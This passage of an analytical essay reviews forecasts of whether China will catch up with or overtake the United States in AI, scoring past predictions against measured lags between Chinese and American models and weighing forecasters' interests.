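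The split was partly by age, with 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The survey offers little support for a single winner, because even its most concentrated answer leaves two or three actors, though these could be companies in the same country. More than half of respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI further.

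The longest-running expert panel, from the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasts when AGI will arrive. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. The panel's definition is demanding, since the AI has to beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. If AGI takes until 2050, China will have had more than two decades to learn to make advanced chips, and the AI Futures Project's reasoning implies that the American advantage could be gone by then.

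Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts without betting money, has a few questions on Chinese leadership, but few people answer them. By October 2025 only 17 people had answered *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024). They put the chance at 25 per cent, with a range from 15 to 50. The question counts ambiguous cases as "yes", which favours China, and the largest model may not be the best.

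Several forecasts have dates close enough to check:

- Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether, if a Chinese firm trained a frontier model before 2027, one such model would have used mainly Chinese chips. In 2024, 27 forecasters said 71 per cent. By late 2026 Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to have disclosed training on Huawei's chips, so the answer may depend on whether its models count as frontier models.
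- A reader's comment on the blog of Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, quotes an average date of 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. The date is apparently for the first Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. No Chinese model was known to have reached that level by early December.
- State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* repeats a prediction from a yearly report published by an AI investor. It expected a Chinese laboratory to take first place on a major general ranking before the October 2026 edition. Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding in July, but the prediction excludes wins on a single kind of task. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 came third.

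Recorded Future (2025), an American company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, judged that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in AI for any sustained period before 2030. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry may not make a profit until 2030 because of its price war, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", but softened the remark within hours. He was then trying to persuade Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

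### What the three governments say

American intelligence agencies name China as the main rival in AI but do not publish odds on the outcome. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced the latest assessment on 18 March. The assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Dawn reported that the 2025 edition said China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Both editions describe China's ambition and ability but do not predict that it will succeed.

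American leaders disagree even about how power is distributed today. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after taking office in 2025 that the country faced "a multipolar world". It also reports a survey in which 61 per cent of Republicans called the United States the single most powerful nation, while 71 per cent of Democrats saw it as one powerful country among others.

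Chinese and Russian officials have predicted a multipolar world for decades. Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin signed a joint declaration on it in April 1997, and Russia's 2023 foreign policy doctrine says that such a world is taking shape. Since late 2023 Chinese officials have called for an "equal and orderly" multipolar world. These statements describe what both governments want as much as what they expect. The 1997 declaration was badly premature, since American primacy lasted at least another decade.

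Yan Xuetong, a leading Chinese scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University, disagreed with the official line and made a more accurate forecast. In 2013 he predicted that the United States and China would be the world's two superpowers by 2023, which is close to how most analysts now describe AI.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, summed up China's new AI plan by saying that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the Americans by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. He urged his audience to take this seriously. No Chinese model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which starts in 2023, so the first two dates have passed without the predicted results.

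Schmidt then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018. Its final report, in March 2021, said that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years "if current trends do not change". Halfway through that decade, China has not done so. The forecast is hard to score because it was conditional, but the government mostly ignored one of the commission's main recommendations, which was to raise non-military federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The figure for 2025 was about a tenth of that. America kept its lead because private companies spent far more than the commission had envisioned the government spending. The commission was right that the United States depended dangerously on Taiwan for chips, and it still does.

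In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later, and American companies have led ever since. Chaillan had quit in frustration with Pentagon bureaucracy, and his complaints about slow adoption hold up better than his forecast. The Pentagon's Replicator drone programme, for example, ran late. His 15 to 20 years end in 2036 at the earliest, so he could still be right about the outcome, but it was not settled in 2021.

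After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, the opposite mistake, underestimating China's progress, became common. In May 2024 Schmidt said that America was probably two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity", partly because China was short of chips. China's lag was then about 14 months, the longest that Epoch AI has recorded. That November he told a Harvard audience that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back and was shocked by its progress.

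People who expected export controls to leave China years behind were right about chips but wrong about AI models. Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chinese laboratories obtained American chips despite the controls and learned from American models. The AI Futures Project made a milder version of the same mistake in 2025 when it wrote that successes like DeepSeek's R1 would be harder to achieve, as China had another such success with Kimi K3 a year later.

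The claims of July 2026 went wrong fastest. Axios wrote that America's cushion "may have collapsed far faster than expected", relying on rankings by users' votes, where the gap had shrunk. Fortune (2026) notes that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on the Arena ranking and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 300-point gap means that users preferred GPT-4 about 85 per cent of the time. By 2026 they preferred the leading American model to the best Chinese one a little more than half the time. But a week later Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking tests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire used those tests on 31 July to dispute Moonshot's claim that its model was comparable to Claude Fable.

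Axios had added that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the American lead, and by November American models were well ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Press coverage had also reversed by then, with Tom's Hardware writing about China's "floundering frontier".

| Date | Claim about China's lag | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Two to three years (Schmidt) | About 14 months |
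| 2025 | Three to six months through 2028 (AI Futures Project) | Four to eight months in 2026 |
| July 2026 | The lead is "gone" (Axios) | Four to five months on the ECI |
| November 2026 | Could reach nine months (Tom's Hardware) | Six to seven months |

At least one forecast came true. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew forecasts from 136 people on Metaculus. They gave it an 83 per cent chance, and Metaculus ruled in May 2024 that it had happened. One success is weak evidence of accuracy, since even good forecasters should see about one in six of their 83 per cent predictions fail. The question also covered only whether China would stay in the competition, which was easier to foresee than who would win it.

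### How far to trust the present forecasts

The best forecast for the next year or two is probably that the lag will stay about the same. A forecast of seven months made at any time since 2023 would never have been off by more than seven months, while Schmidt was off by at least ten. This comparison is a little unfair, because seven months is an average calculated afterwards. In early 2024, a forecaster who assumed no change would have said about a year and missed the improvement in Chinese models that followed, though that error is still smaller than most of the errors in confident forecasts.

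A forecast of no change is much less useful for judging whether anyone will dominate. Scenarios such as Aschenbrenner's and *AI 2027* predict a break in the trend, when AI starts to do most AI research. Several years without such a break would look the same whether it was one year away or impossible. The forecasts that failed were about ordinary competition between companies and governments, so their failure is only weak evidence against these scenarios. It is better evidence against confident predictions about which country will be ahead when the break comes.

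The forecasters' interests also deserve some weight. Huang wanted to sell chips to China and said China would win. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and says they could produce a long American lead. Chinese and Russian officials want a multipolar world and say it is coming. Their reasons can still be good, and Anthropic's claim that chips limit China has held up better than Huang's prediction. But Anthropic has a stake in the policy, and its claim that the lead could reach 24 months needs much stronger evidence than it has offered.

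Experts have made a different mistake about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in late 2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If experts are still underestimating it, AGI may come well before 2050, perhaps before China can make enough of its own chips. American companies would then probably still have most of the world's compute, with Chinese laboratories some months behind.
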